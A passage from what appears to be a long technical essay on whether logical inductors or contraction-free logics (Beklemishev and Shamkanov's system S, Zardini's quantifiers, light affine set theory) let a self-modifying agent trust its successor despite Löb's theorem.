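The post extends this idea to include evidence about a sentence's probability. Each piece of evidence penalises the probabilities that disagree with it, and the sentence receives the range of probabilities with the lowest total penalty. A proof of the sentence penalises a probability q by (1 − q)², and a disproof penalises it by q², each multiplied by the weight of that evidence. With only the two proofs above, the penalty is again lowest at 8/9. A proof that the probability is at least 0.9 penalises only values below 0.9, so without other evidence the range is 0.9 to 1. A parent could therefore treat its successor's proof that an act is probably safe as a reason to think the act is safe.

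Readers of the post objected that strong evidence of strong evidence for a claim needn't be strong evidence for the claim. The author replied that the strengths multiply, so they shrink with each step. Another reader suspected that Löb's theorem would apply again if the system proved that a sentence has probability 1 and also proved "if it has probability 1, then it holds". The author answered that the usual notion of consistency doesn't apply to the system, which is built to tolerate inconsistent theories. It is therefore unclear what the probabilities guarantee. Nothing connects the length of a proof in an inconsistent theory with the truth of its conclusion, and in the example, whether the gate looks safe depends on three bits. The post doesn't prove that an agent using the system would approve good successors and reject bad ones. The time needed to compute the ranges also grows exponentially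 with the length of proof considered.

### A market in sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues instead define good reasoning by what it prevents, using an imaginary market with one kind of share for each sentence. A share in sentence A pays one dollar if A is true and nothing if it is false. Every day n, the reasoner sets a price Pₙ(A), which serves as its probability for A, and anyone may buy or sell at that price. Meanwhile, a slow process prints theorems one after another.

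A trader is a program that converts each day's prices into orders. It must be efficient, meaning its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Roughly, a trader exploits the market if, given the theorems printed so far, its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no efficient trader can exploit.

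This condition has many consequences. For example, take a list of theorems that a program can write down quickly but that have very long proofs. Suppose the price of the nth theorem on day n was below 90 cents for infinitely many n. A trader could buy a share on one of those days, wait for the proof, and then buy again on a later one. It would gain at least 10 cents each time and never risk more than a dollar. Since no trader can do this, the price of the nth theorem on day n must approach one dollar as n grows, even if the proofs take far longer to arrive.

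To build a logical inductor, Garrabrant and colleagues combine all efficient traders, each with a budget, into one large trader. Each day, their algorithm sets prices at which this trader can gain almost nothing. The proof that such prices exist uses an adjustment that raises the price of whatever the trader would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell. If the trader's orders vary continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the adjustment leaves some prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only at one dollar and sells only at zero, so it cannot profit. The algorithm searches for prices close enough to these to keep the gain on day n to at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, so the total gain over all days is at most one dollar.

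The algorithm is computable because its prices on any given day are not coherent. They become coherent only in the limit.

### How the price of the sentence moves

On the market, Q becomes a series of sentences, one for each day, where Qₙ is equivalent to "the price of Qₙ on day n is below 50 cents". Suppose the price of Q₁₀ on day 10 is 30 cents. Then Q₁₀ is true, and anyone who bought a share gains 70 cents. If the price of Q₁₁ on day 11 is 70 cents, then Q₁₁ is false, and anyone who sold a share gains 70 cents.

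A trader can buy when the price of Qₙ on day n is below 49 cents, or sell when it is above 51 cents. If such prices kept occurring, the trader would exploit the market, so these prices must eventually stop. The same holds for 49.9 and 50.1 cents, and for any smaller gap around 50 cents, so the price approaches 50 cents as n grows. It never has to be exactly 50 cents. A trader cannot profit from the remaining difference because its orders must vary continuously with the price, so it can't switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents.

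On a late day, the price might be a tiny fraction of a cent below 50 cents, which makes Qₙ true, or a tiny fraction above, which makes it false. The proportion of true sentences in the series keeps returning arbitrarily close to one half. After day n, anyone with enough computing power can work out whether Qₙ is true, and its price moves towards one dollar or zero.

Other claims about prices approximately follow the open-interval principle. If the price of a sentence is between a and b, and more than a small margin away from both, then the claim that the price is between a and b has a price close to one dollar. The margin and the claim's distance from one dollar both approach zero over time.

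### Trust in later prices

A logical inductor also comes to expect that no bounded search will find a contradiction in its theory. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "no contradiction has a proof of at most f(n) symbols" approaches one dollar as n increases. The price of the unrestricted claim that the theory is consistent converges to a value strictly between zero and one dollar. An agent can therefore bet that none of the proofs it might actually meet will prove a contradiction, without proving its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem forbids.

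The result most relevant to successors concerns the inductor's own future. Roughly, for any probability p,

P_now(A, given that P_later(A) > p) is at least about p.

A logical inductor assigns at least about 95% probability today to "opening the gate is safe", conditional on its assigning more than 95% tomorrow. Its probability today also roughly equals the average probability it expects to assign on any later day, so it never expects its beliefs to move in a particular direction.

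Here, the sentence used in Löb's proof does not cause trust in later prices to push up the price of a false sentence A, such as "opening all the gates is safe". Let L be "if the later price of L is above 95 cents, then A". Once the market has ruled out A, L amounts to "the later price of L is not above 95 cents". This is Q with 95 cents in place of 50, so its price on the day in question approaches 95 cents.

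A logical inductor's trust in its later prices has to allow for self-referential sentences. Take a sentence equivalent to "my later price for this sentence is below 50 cents". If the later price turns out to be at least 50 cents, the sentence is false, so its price today, conditional on that outcome, should be close to zero and not 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues handle this by replacing the sharp condition that the later price is above a threshold p with a gradual one, which counts a price barely above p only in part. A logical inductor can thus expect to misprice paradoxes later and still trust its later prices on ordinary questions.

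### One irreversible change

All of these results hold in the limit, for infinite sequences of sentences that a program can list efficiently. They don't guarantee any particular price on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor. One could therefore set the price of "the rewrite is safe" at 99 cents on the day the agent decides whether to rewrite itself, regardless of the facts, and the altered prices would still satisfy the definition.

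Mistakes in the market are tolerable because trading continues after them. A trader that spots an error makes a limited profit, the true answer arrives, and similar errors become rarer. But an agent that has made a bad and irreversible change to its own code may never get to use what it has learned. Even for repeated decisions, the agent can't tell how long to wait for reliable prices, because the known bounds on how fast prices improve are poor.

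The self-trust theorem also covers only later prices from the same algorithm. A successor with a rewritten program is a different reasoner, so the parent has to form beliefs about its reliability from evidence, much as it would about any other machine. If there are many successors and their mistakes are small, the parent can learn from their record. But the first successor of a new kind has no record, and the parent may need to decide whether to hand over control before there is one.

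## Whether dropping contraction removes the Löbian obstacle

Löb's proof follows Curry's argument, so dropping contraction might block Löb's theorem too and let an agent trust a successor that uses the same system. Löb's proof does fail in some logics without contraction, but the best-studied of these still doesn't let an agent trust such a successor, and the obstacle remains in one contraction-free version of arithmetic.

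### The premise that Löb's proof uses twice

Löb's sentence L is equivalent to □L → A. The contraction is easy to miss in the usual presentation, so here is that part of the proof in sequents:

1. □L, □□L ⊢ □A. This follows from the construction of L by D1 and D2.
2. □L, □L ⊢ □A. By D3, □L can supply the premise □□L.
3. □L ⊢ □A. Contraction makes the two premises one.

Without contraction the proof stops at line 2. Adding the assumption □A → A gives □L, □L ⊢ A, and conditional proof then gives □L ⊢ □L → A. The right-hand side is L, so the argument has only derived □L → L, the reflection principle for L, from the reflection principle for A. It has not proved A or L.

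Löb's proof uses contraction only on a premise that begins with □. A logic that bans contraction in general can therefore still prove Löb's theorem if it allows □-contraction, the rule that infers Γ, □A ⊢ C from Γ, □A, □A ⊢ C. The usual reasons for banning contraction on the liar don't obviously apply to □-contraction, because □L means that there is a string of symbols that proves L, and a proof can be used any number of times.

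### Gödel's theorem with almost no logic

In *Some abstract versions of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem based on non-classical logics*, Beklemishev and Shamkanov (2018) worked out how much contraction Gödel's second theorem needs. The theorem matters for trust because ¬□⊥, the claim of consistency, is the reflection principle for ⊥, so an agent that cannot prove it cannot prove the principle in general.

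They start from a setting without "and", "if" or "not". An abstract provability structure consists of some sentences, a relation x ≤ y ("y follows from x"), a sentence ⊤ that counts as an axiom, a sentence ⊥ that counts as a contradiction, and two operators. □x means that x is provable, and ⊠x means that x is refutable. There are four conditions:

- C1. If x ≤ y, then □x ≤ □y and ⊠y ≤ ⊠x.
- C2. ⊤ ≤ ⊠⊥. The system proves that ⊥ is refutable.
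- C3. If x ≤ □y and x ≤ ⊠y, then x ≤ ⊠⊤. If some sentence is both provable and refutable, then so is the axiom.
- C4. ⊠x ≤ □⊠x. This is the counterpart of D3.

The system is inconsistent if ⊤ ≤ ⊥. The sentence ⊠⊤ expresses inconsistency, so to refute it is to prove consistency. Now suppose that some sentence p is equivalent to its own refutability, p = ⊠p. (Gödel used a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, which this language cannot express. Robert Jeroslow noticed that refutability works as well.)

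1. ⊠p ≤ □⊠p by C4, and □⊠p ≤ □p by C1. So ⊠p ≤ □p.
2. Trivially, ⊠p ≤ ⊠p. By C3, lines 1 and 2 together give ⊠p ≤ ⊠⊤, which means that p ≤ ⊠⊤.
3. Suppose the system refutes ⊠⊤, so that ⊠⊤ ≤ ⊥. Then p ≤ ⊥, and C1 gives ⊠⊥ ≤ ⊠p.
4. By C2, ⊤ ≤ ⊠⊥ ≤ ⊠p = p ≤ ⊥. The system is inconsistent.

A consistent system with such a sentence therefore cannot refute ⊠⊤. Line 2 also yields ⊠⊠⊤ ≤ ⊠⊤ by C1. This is the formalised version of the theorem, in which the system itself proves that if its consistency is provable, then it is inconsistent.

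The argument needs the self-referential sentence. *Fixed points in abstract provability structures* (Kumasaka and Kurahashi, 2026) describes a structure whose only sentences are ⊤ and ⊥, where □ leaves each sentence unchanged and ⊠ swaps them. The structure meets all four conditions but has no sentence equivalent to its own refutability. It refutes its own inconsistency, since ⊠⊤ is ⊥.

C3 depends on contraction. In a logic with "if" and "not", ⊠y is □¬y, and D2 gives □y, □¬y ⊢ □⊥ with each premise used once. If both premises come from x, the list on the left becomes x, x, and reducing it to the single x in C3 takes contraction. The proof above applies C3 only where x is ⊠p, which is □¬p and so begins with □. Beklemishev and Shamkanov conclude that □-contraction is enough for the second incompleteness theorem, given the three derivability conditions and the sentence p.

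Adding conjunction doesn't remove the dependence on contraction. Kumasaka and Kurahashi prove an abstract form of Löb's theorem for structures with conjunction, but they need a stronger version of C3: if x ≤ □y and x ≤ ⊠(y ∧ z), then x ≤ ⊠z. This condition also combines two conclusions drawn from x as if x had supplied only one. They don't address structural rules.

*Current Research on Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* (Cheng 2020) lists this result among the generalisations of Gödel's theorem because it assumes so little about the logic, and that classification seems right. The result extends the Löbian obstacle to many logics that restrict contraction. Only logics that also lack □-contraction might still avoid it.

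### A modal logic in which the argument fails

Beklemishev and Shamkanov built a system called S to show that such logics exist. It combines affine logic with K4, the standard modal logic of the three derivability conditions. Its sentences contain →, ⊥, □ and atomic letters, but no numbers, so it cannot use the diagonal lemma and instead has an operator fp. If every occurrence of x in a formula A(x) is under a □, then fp x.A(x) is a sentence interchangeable with A(fp x.A(x)). For example, fp x.□x is a Henkin sentence, equivalent to the statement that it is provable, and fp x.□¬x is equivalent to the statement that it is refutable.

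A proof in S starts from lines with the same sentence on both sides of the turnstile, or with ⊥ on the left. Idle premises may stand beside them, so weakening holds. The rules for → are those of affine logic, and the rule for □ is:

from Γ, □Δ ⊢ A infer □Γ, □Δ ⊢ □A.

The rule for □ in S adds a □ to each premise, though a premise that already has one may stay as it is. This differs slightly from the textbook rule for K4, which leads from Γ, □Γ ⊢ A to □Γ ⊢ □A, so that a single □B replaces both B and □B. The construction of L gives L, □L ⊢ A, and the textbook rule turns this into □L ⊢ □A, which is line 3 of Löb's proof. A designer who dropped contraction but kept the textbook rule could therefore still prove Löb's theorem. In S the same step gives only □L, □L ⊢ □A.

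S has no cut rule, but a size argument like the one for naive truth shows that adding cut would yield no new theorems. This makes it easy to establish that something is unprovable, because one can work backwards through every possible proof. Take the formalised version of Gödel's theorem:

□(□⊥ → ⊥) ⊢ □⊥.

The last step of a proof would have to be the □ rule, since both sentences begin with □. The line above it would then be one of these:

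- □⊥ → ⊥ ⊢ ⊥. Using this premise requires a proof of □⊥ from no premises. That in turn requires a proof of ⊥ from no premises, and no rule gives one.
- □(□⊥ → ⊥) ⊢ ⊥. No rule ends in this line, because S can remove a □ from a premise only while also removing one from the conclusion.
- ⊢ ⊥, with the original premise idle. Again, no rule gives it.

So S does not prove the formalised theorem. Löb's rule, which leads from □A ⊢ A to ⊢ A, also fails in S. Let H be the Henkin sentence fp x.□x. S proves □H ⊢ H, because the two sides are interchangeable. But a proof of H requires an earlier proof of □H, which in turn requires an earlier proof of H, so H has no finite proof.

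S also has infinitely many non-equivalent sentences that are each equivalent to their own refutability, whereas with contraction and weakening all such sentences are equivalent to □⊥. It likewise has infinitely many non-equivalent Henkin sentences. Beklemishev and Shamkanov obtain these sentences by renaming the bound variable, since S has no rule that identifies fp x.□x with fp y.□y. A similar failure occurs even without a change of variable. H is equivalent to □□H and is therefore a fixed point of □□x, as is fp x.□□x. But S cannot derive fp x.□□x from H, because a backward proof search produces only sequents with the two sentences, preceded by varying numbers of boxes, on opposite sides of the turnstile.

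Logics with contraction behave differently from those without it. *On a Theorem by Bezboruah & Shepherdson* considers a radical reading of one of the logician Georg Kreisel's views.

In that paper's (2026) formulation, any theory that contains a very weak arithmetic and proves the derivability conditions for some formula also proves Löb's principle for that formula. In S, □ meets all three conditions, but Löb's principle still fails. The intuitionistic logics in *Lewis and Brouwer meet Strong Löb* (2024) are a closer comparison, because fixed points can be added to them by stipulation too. In those logics, the added fixed points are enough to yield a strong form of Löb's principle.

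### Proofs that never end

Beklemishev and Shamkanov also describe a variant, S\*, which has the same rules as S but allows infinite proofs. In S\*, the endless search for a proof of H counts as a proof, in which H holds because □H does, □H holds because H does, and so on. This resembles the chain of mathematicians who each believed a theorem because an advisor had proved it.

Löb's rule holds in S\*, although the formalised version of Gödel's theorem still fails. The three dead ends in the backward search apply to infinite proofs too, since each search halts after a step or two. An agent that used S\* would still face the full Löbian obstacle, because whenever it proved □A → A, it would also prove A. It could not, however, prove the corresponding general fact about itself.

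### What an agent would gain

Löb's theorem showed that a proof of trust would be disastrous. Such a proof would be less dangerous in S, which avoids Löb's rule, but S does not supply one. The parent at the dam needs □Safe(b) → Safe(b) for every act b, and S does not prove this. If Safe(b) is an atomic sentence, no rule of S ends in □Safe(b) ⊢ Safe(b). The parent can still show that its successor will do only what the successor has proved safe, but not that those acts are safe.

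S does not prove ¬□⊥ for the same reason, so it is not a counterexample to the plain form of Gödel's theorem. Beklemishev and Shamkanov call S a "toy" example. They expected to find a counterexample by adding an operator like the exponential ! and a sentence a that is equivalent to ◇!a, where ◇ means "it is not refutable that", but they left this for future work.

A more direct approach is to add □A → A to S as an axiom for every A. Łukasiewicz's values show that this is consistent for the bare modal system. If □A has the same value as A, the new axioms have the value 1, the rules of S all pass the test by shortfalls, and every fixed point has a value, by the same kind of argument as for the liar. The sentence equivalent to its own refutability has the value ½. The enlarged system cannot prove ⊥, because ⊥ has the value 0, but it does prove ¬□⊥, which is one of the new axioms.

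This result is limited because □ behaves here like truth. A → □A also has the value 1, which would mean that everything true is provable. The values show that the rules of S allow full trust, but not that an agent could have such trust in proofs that a program searches for and checks.

Full trust would also bring back endless delay, because the button agent's argument for waiting uses each premise only once. The argument needs reasoning by cases on whether the agent presses on day 2, but a logic without contraction can still allow this when a calculation settles whether it does. Banning contraction therefore does not protect against the procrastination paradox.

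### Provability in contraction-free arithmetic

For an agent that inspects real programs, □ has to be a statement about codes of proofs. Shamkanov studied a version of first-order arithmetic based on affine logic, in work that was unpublished when he and Beklemishev described S. This arithmetic lacks contraction in general but admits □-contraction, so Gödel's second theorem holds for it. Beklemishev (2016) announced the same result in the abstract of a talk. The Löbian obstacle therefore remains for an agent that uses this arithmetic.

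We can expect □-contraction in other arithmetics too, because equations are reusable, even in affine logic, if the logic lets one substitute equals for equals in any formula. Such a logic proves "x = x ⊗ x = x", since each half is a theorem. Given x = y once, one can replace the second x in each half and obtain "x = y ⊗ x = y".

Checking a proof is a calculation, so a language with symbols for computable functions can express "n codes a proof of A" as an equation, f(n) = 0. If some number satisfies the equation, substitution of equals lets the equation be used twice with that same number, so □A yields □A ⊗ □A. To avoid the Löbian obstacle, an arithmetic would have to restrict substitution of equals or give up another ingredient of Löb's proof, such as D3 or the diagonal lemma. Restricting substitution would be awkward for an agent that has to calculate.

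Other weak systems come closer to proving their own consistency, though not simply by dropping contraction. In *The Consistency of Arithmetic*, Brady (2012) studies arithmetic in a weak logic called MC, using Robert Meyer's technique of metavaluations. He describes his results as in "stark contrast" to Gödel's theorems. One result is that if the arithmetic proves "A or B", then it proves A or proves B, at least when particular numbers replace the variables. But a consistency proof helps an agent trust its own system only if the agent can carry out the proof within that system.

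Pakhomov (2019), in *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency*, keeps classical logic, including contraction, and weakens the mathematics instead. His theory proves that each particular finite number exists, but not that every number has a successor. It also proves a natural statement of its own consistency. Dan Willard had earlier found theories that prove their own consistency, but he used the diagonal lemma to construct some of their axioms. An agent with such a theory could prove its system consistent, but if it numbered the days, it could not prove that every day is followed by another.

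Beklemishev and Shamkanov concluded that no one had yet found a convincing example of a mathematical theory in a weak logic that escapes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Priest remarked in Inference that logicians had done little work on arithmetic without contraction. It remains open whether a useful arithmetic without contraction can consistently prove □A → A for every A, where □ means provability in that same arithmetic.

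## How much mathematics a contraction-free theory of truth keeps

An agent that gives up contraction still has to reason about every gate, every day and every input to a program. The consistency proofs for naive truth cover "and", "or", "if" and "not" fairly easily. "Every" is harder because, without contraction, it splits into two quantifiers, just as "and" splits into & and ⊗, and only one of them is compatible with naive truth.

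### Two readings of "every"

Suppose the agent assumes that every gate at the dam is sound. On the additive reading, written ∀x A(x), the agent can use one copy of this premise to conclude either that gate 3 is sound or that gate 7 is sound, but not both. To prove ∀x A(x), the agent proves A(x) for an arbitrary x and counts the premises of that proof only once. These are the textbook quantifier rules, and they generalise the rules for additive conjunction, &.

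On the multiplicative reading, written ⨂x A(x) here, the premise supplies all its instances together, like an endless conjunction A(t₁) ⊗ A(t₂) ⊗ A(t₃) and so on. Nicolai and colleagues compare the difference to that between "any" and "every". Zardini's theory of truth has only the multiplicative quantifier, with these rules:

- To use it: from Γ, A(t₁), A(t₂), A(t₃), … ⊢ C infer Γ, ⨂x A(x) ⊢ C.
- To prove it: from Γ₁ ⊢ A(t₁), Γ₂ ⊢ A(t₂), Γ₃ ⊢ A(t₃), … infer Γ₁, Γ₂, Γ₃, … ⊢ ⨂x A(x).

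An agent planning to route water through all the gates would want the multiplicative reading of "every gate is sound", since the plan relies on each gate. But if that sentence is a theorem, the additive form is enough, because the agent can repeat the proof for each gate. The additive quantifier therefore restricts the agent only when the universal claim is an assumption, such as "suppose the inspector is right about every gate".

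Da Ré and Rosenblatt, in *Contraction, Infinitary Quantifiers, and Omega Paradoxes*, raise several objections to Zardini's rules. The rules need a name for every object, so they cover at most as many objects as there are whole numbers. The rule for proving ⨂x A(x) also goes beyond classical logic, which doesn't allow the step from infinitely many separate proofs to a general claim. An agent has the further problem that it can't write down a proof with infinitely many branches, although it might reason about one from a finite description.

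### How an endless supply brings contraction back

The multiplicative quantifier also has a more serious fault, which comes from the arithmetic of infinite lists. If x doesn't occur in A, then ⨂x A is an endless supply of copies of A. Taking one copy out leaves an endless supply, so

⨂x A ⊢ A ⊗ ⨂x A.

Splitting the copies into odd-numbered and even-numbered ones gives two infinite supplies, so ⨂x A also yields ⨂x A ⊗ ⨂x A. This is contraction for the sentence ⨂x A, even though contraction is not one of the rules. In *A multiplicative ingredient for ω-inconsistency*, Fjellstad compares such reasoning to Hilbert's Grand Hotel, which has infinitely many rooms, all occupied, and can still take a new guest if everyone moves up one room.

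With naive truth, this is enough to produce a paradox. Let F be a sentence equivalent to ⨂x ¬Tr(F), which combines infinitely many copies of the claim that F is not true.

1. ⨂x ¬Tr(F) ⊢ Tr(F). By the construction of F, and capture.
2. ¬Tr(F), ⨂x ¬Tr(F) ⊢ ⊥. Line 1 supplies Tr(F), which contradicts the other premise.
3. ⨂x ¬Tr(F) ⊢ ⊥. The endless supply provides both premises of line 2.
4. ⊢ ¬Tr(F). By release, Tr(F) leads to F, and so to the premise of line 3.
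5. ⊢ ⨂x ¬Tr(F). By the rule for proving ⨂, with the proof of line 4 on every branch.
6. ⊢ ⊥. By cut, from lines 5 and 3.

Petersen shows that banning quantifiers whose variable doesn't occur in the quantified formula would not avoid the problem. He joins to A a trivial theorem that contains x, such as "if x is true, then x is true", and the same argument with the infinite list still works.

Nicolai and colleagues explain more fully why Zardini's full theory is inconsistent. They translate affine logic with the exponential into the logic of the multiplicative quantifier by replacing every !A with ⨂x A, where x does not occur free in A. A formula is provable exactly when its translation is. The quantifier therefore acts as an exponential in these cases, and the exponential is inconsistent with naive truth.

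Zardini had published a cut-elimination proof that seemed to rule this out. Fjellstad found a cut that Zardini's procedure fails to remove. Nicolai and colleagues think that extra conditions could repair that case, but they identify a deeper error: the procedure keeps only one branch of a step that has infinitely many. From P(t₁) ⊢ P(t₁), P(t₂) ⊢ P(t₂) and so on, the rule for ⨂ correctly gives P(t₁), P(t₂), … ⊢ ⨂x P(x). If the procedure kept only the first branch, it would end with P(t₁) ⊢ ⨂x P(x), and the agent could infer from the soundness of gate 1 that all the gates are sound.

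They also show that one can eliminate cuts if the truth predicate is removed, using a generalised cut rule that removes infinitely many sentences at once. The multiplicative quantifier is therefore consistent by itself. The proof relies on the sentences in the cuts getting simpler, which naive truth prevents. A designer who wants naive truth has to use the additive quantifier, which the size argument for affine logic covers.

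### Sets with the same members

In ordinary mathematics, sets with the same members are identical. Grishin's set theory lacks this principle, called extensionality, and Grishin showed that adding it makes contraction provable. The argument uses the fact that equations are reusable even in affine logic. Let A be any sentence that doesn't contain x, let a be the set {x : A}, and let V be {x : x = x}, the set of everything. If A holds, then everything belongs to a.

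1. From A, it follows that a and V have the same members. The proof takes an arbitrary x and uses A once.
2. So A ⊢ a = V, by extensionality.
3. a = V ⊢ (a = V) ⊗ (a = V), since equations are reusable.
4. a = V ⊢ A. The number 0 belongs to V, so it belongs to a, which means that A holds.
5. So A ⊢ A ⊗ A.

This works for every sentence A, including the one in Russell's paradox, so the theory becomes inconsistent.

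Without extensionality, identity is very strict. *Light Affine Set Theory* (Terui 2004) defines t = u to mean that u belongs to every set that t belongs to, and shows that the theory proves t = u only when t and u are the same expression. So it can't prove that {x : A or B} is identical to {x : B or A}. An agent could prove that two descriptions pick out the same safe acts, but it could not then substitute one description for the other in every context. This is inconvenient for mathematics, where such substitutions are constant. It matters less for an agent that reasons about programs, since programs with different code are different programs even if they always give the same output.

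### Arithmetic with truth in Łukasiewicz's logic

A theory can also keep ordinary arithmetic and drop contraction only for sentences about truth. Greg Restall studied such a theory in Łukasiewicz's logic, where the liar has the value ½, and found that it is ω-inconsistent. Petr Hájek, Jeff Paris and John Shepherdson later showed that the theory is consistent but has no model whose numbers are only 0, 1, 2 and so on.

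The truth values explain the result. Let μ be a sentence equivalent to "for some number n, n uses of this sentence lead to absurdity". Expressing μ requires a truth predicate and a function that takes each n to a name of the sentence μ → (μ → … → ⊥) with n arrows. If μ has the value v, each use adds a shortfall of 1 − v, so the claim about n has the value n(1 − v), capped at 1. The value of the whole "for some n" claim is the least upper bound of these values.

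Suppose v is 0.9. Ten uses have a total shortfall of 1, so the claim about n = 10 is fully true, and μ should have the value 1. The same happens for any other value below 1 if n is large enough, so v must be 1. But then no number of uses leads to absurdity, and the claim about n has the value 0 for every standard n. The only way to give μ the value 1 is to add a nonstandard number for which the claim is true. This is the ω-inconsistency that Restall found.

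Da Ré and Rosenblatt cite a general version of the argument by Andrew Bacon. It applies to any theory of naive truth that has enough arithmetic and meets two conditions on "some". The first is that if B follows from A, then "some x is B" follows from "some x is A". The second is that "for some x, if A, then x is B" follows from "if A, then some x is B". Zardini's quantifiers meet both conditions, and his rule for infinitely many premises then combines the separate denials into an outright contradiction. The additive rules of affine logic do not support the second condition in general, because which x is B may depend on A. Bacon's argument therefore doesn't apply directly to theories like Grishin's.

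Induction causes a similar problem because, as Petersen points out, it can turn the ω-inconsistency into a plain inconsistency. The property fails for 0, and if it fails for n it fails for n + 1, so induction proves that no number has it, which contradicts μ. An agent with this theory could apply induction freely to water levels and program steps, but not to the truth of its successors' reports.

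### Why induction needs reuse

Proofs by induction rely on contraction, although ordinary notation doesn't show it. Suppose A(0) holds, and let the step be "if A(n), then A(n + 1)". Proving A(1000) uses the step a thousand times. Without contraction, each use of a premise counts separately, so the theory needs some guarantee that the step is available as many times as the proof requires.

Contraction-free naive set theory handles particular cases well but general claims poorly. Terui notes that, for every computable function, the theory can prove the correct value for each particular input. But he compares its strength to Robinson's Q, a weak arithmetic without induction. The set theory can define a set that provably contains 0, 1, 2 and so on and nothing else that has a name, yet it has no induction for that set. Yatabe found that a constructive theory of this kind cannot prove that its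 set of numbers is crisp, meaning that each thing either belongs to it or doesn't. The proof constructs an object that is its own successor.

### Rationing reuse

Jean-Yves Girard's *Light linear logic* (1998) allows reuse but tracks how deeply a proof depends on it. Cut elimination in effect runs a proof as a program, and Girard looked for a logic in which the time this takes doesn't depend on how complicated the cut sentences are. Unrestricted comprehension is then harmless, because it only lets short sentences stand for complicated ones.

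Terui builds his set theory on a simpler version of this logic. A sentence !A is reusable, as before, but the rule of use, from !A to A, is gone. This blocks the liar about reusable truth at its second line. In exchange there is a second operator, §, which marks a conclusion as lying one level deeper:

- From B ⊢ A infer !B ⊢ !A. There may be at most one premise.
- From Γ, Δ ⊢ A infer !Γ, §Δ ⊢ §A.

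A proof may use a reusable premise any number of times, but its conclusion then carries a §, and no general rule removes that mark from an assumption. Induction has a similar restriction, in a form Terui calls light induction. From A(0) and a proof of A(n + 1) from A(n), it follows that if t is a number, then §A(t). This works because a number is defined, roughly, as something one can reach from 0 by a reusable step.

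The function 2ⁿ shows the limits of Terui's theory. Adding 1 requires no §, so one can repeat it y times by light induction, and the theory proves under one § that x + y always exists. Multiplication is repeated addition of the same x, and the theory proves under three §s that the product always exists.

To show that 2ⁿ exists, the agent would start with 1 and double it n times. Let A(n) be "there is a number z equal to 2ⁿ". A(0) is easy to prove. To get from A(n) to A(n + 1), the agent has to add z to itself, so the amount added grows with every step, unlike in multiplication, where it stays the same. Adding z to itself uses the fact that z is a number twice, once for the starting point and once for how many times to add 1. This adds at least one §, so the agent gets from A(n) only to §A(n + 1), and light induction doesn't allow a step that adds a §. Doing the doublings one after another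 would add more §s each time, so no fixed number of §s would be enough for every n.

Terui shows that the functions his theory proves total (defined for every input) are exactly those computable in polynomial time, where the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. His numbers are in effect rows of strokes, so the input n has length n, and a program would need 2ⁿ steps just to write the answer. The theory therefore cannot prove that 2ⁿ has a value for every n, although it can still prove individual cases by calculation, such as 2¹⁰ = 1024.

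The bound comes from cut elimination. Asperti and Roversi (2000) proved that, in the underlying logic, removing all cuts from a proof takes a number of steps polynomial in the proof's size, with a degree that depends on how deeply the operators are nested. If a designer relaxes the first rule to allow several premises, the provably total functions become the elementary ones, which include 2ⁿ and any exponential tower of fixed height, and comprehension remains consistent.

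For an agent, polynomial time is less restrictive than it sounds. Checking a proof line by line takes polynomial time, so the theory can prove that some version of the agent's proof checker always gives an answer. It couldn't prove the same of a planner that takes exponential time in the worst case, even if the planner does always finish. Proofs about fast functions can also be hard to find. Terui admits that his theory is too weak to serve as a working system of mathematics, and that he had difficulty proving even that division, defined by repeated subtraction, always has a value.

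### A paradox about what may not be contracted

The agent also has to know which premises it may reuse. Call a sentence φ contractable if it meets Zardini's two conditions for reuse (φ implies φ ⊗ φ, and the multiplicative "φ or φ" implies φ). Someone who explains the liar paradox by saying that the liar sentence isn't contractable would presumably like to say so in her own language, but Murzi and Rossi argue that she can't.

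They call a sentence contractably true if it holds and is contractable. Let κ be equivalent to "κ is not contractably true". The usual liar argument about κ needs contraction, which the defender refuses, so they take another route:

1. If κ is false, it is contractably true, and so κ holds. Excluded middle gives "κ or not κ", and this now becomes "κ or κ".
2. Suppose κ is contractable. Then "κ or κ" gives κ. Since whatever one can prove is contractable, κ is contractably true. But κ denies this, which is absurd. So κ is not contractable.
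3. It follows that κ is not contractably true, which is just what κ means. So κ is a theorem.
4. Theorems are contractable, so κ is contractable after all, contradicting line 2.

Line 2 uses its supposition four times, so by the ordinary rules of affine logic it shows only that four copies of "κ is contractable" lead to absurdity. Murzi and Rossi rely on a stronger rule, which counts any number of uses as a single assumption that κ is contractable. They justify this rule by arguing that the defender of the contraction-free theory blames contraction however often a proof uses it, so the number of uses shouldn't matter to her. If it does, they argue, she has in effect a separate notion of contractability for each number of uses and can no longer blame contraction in general.

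A defender can reject this stronger rule as contraction under another name. Murzi and Rossi acknowledge that the rule follows from the weaker ones only if contraction is available, and it is hard to see why she should allow contraction for "κ is contractable", which is itself involved in the paradox. She could also accept the series of separate notions, although this brings back levels like Tarski's. Or she could keep the notion out of the agent's language and use it only to discuss the theory from outside. She may deny Murzi and Rossi's assumption that an adequate theory must be able to express such notions about itself.

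Rejecting the stronger rule seems the best of these replies, and an agent would lose little by it. It can still look for a proof that φ implies φ ⊗ φ and reuse φ whenever it finds one. When φ is the liar, it can prove neither this implication nor its negation, since both have the value ½ in Łukasiewicz's logic. The agent then can't assert that the liar is unfit for reuse, but the practical effect is the same, because it has no permission to reuse it.

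### What each theory keeps

The choice of theory therefore matters more than the ban on contraction. Łukasiewicz's logic would best suit an agent that mostly does arithmetic, as long as the agent doesn't trust claims about truth that cover an infinite sequence. An agent that needs self-reference without false claims about infinite sequences could use light affine set theory, though its proofs would be much weaker. No theory in the table consistently combines naive truth with full induction.

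| Theory | Naive truth | Quantifiers | Induction | Consistency proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affine logic with naive truth | yes | additive | none | yes, by cut elimination |
| Grishin's set theory | naive membership, without extensionality | additive | none in general | yes, by cut elimination |
| Zardini's full theory | yes | multiplicative | makes no difference | no, the theory is inconsistent |
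| Zardini's logic without truth | no | multiplicative | no arithmetic included | yes, by cut elimination |
| Arithmetic with truth in Łukasiewicz's logic | yes | highest and lowest values | for sentences without truth | yes, but the theory is ω-inconsistent |
| Light affine set theory | naive membership, without extensionality | additive | light induction | yes, by cut elimination |

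## Whether a contraction-free logic can govern an agent's beliefs and goals

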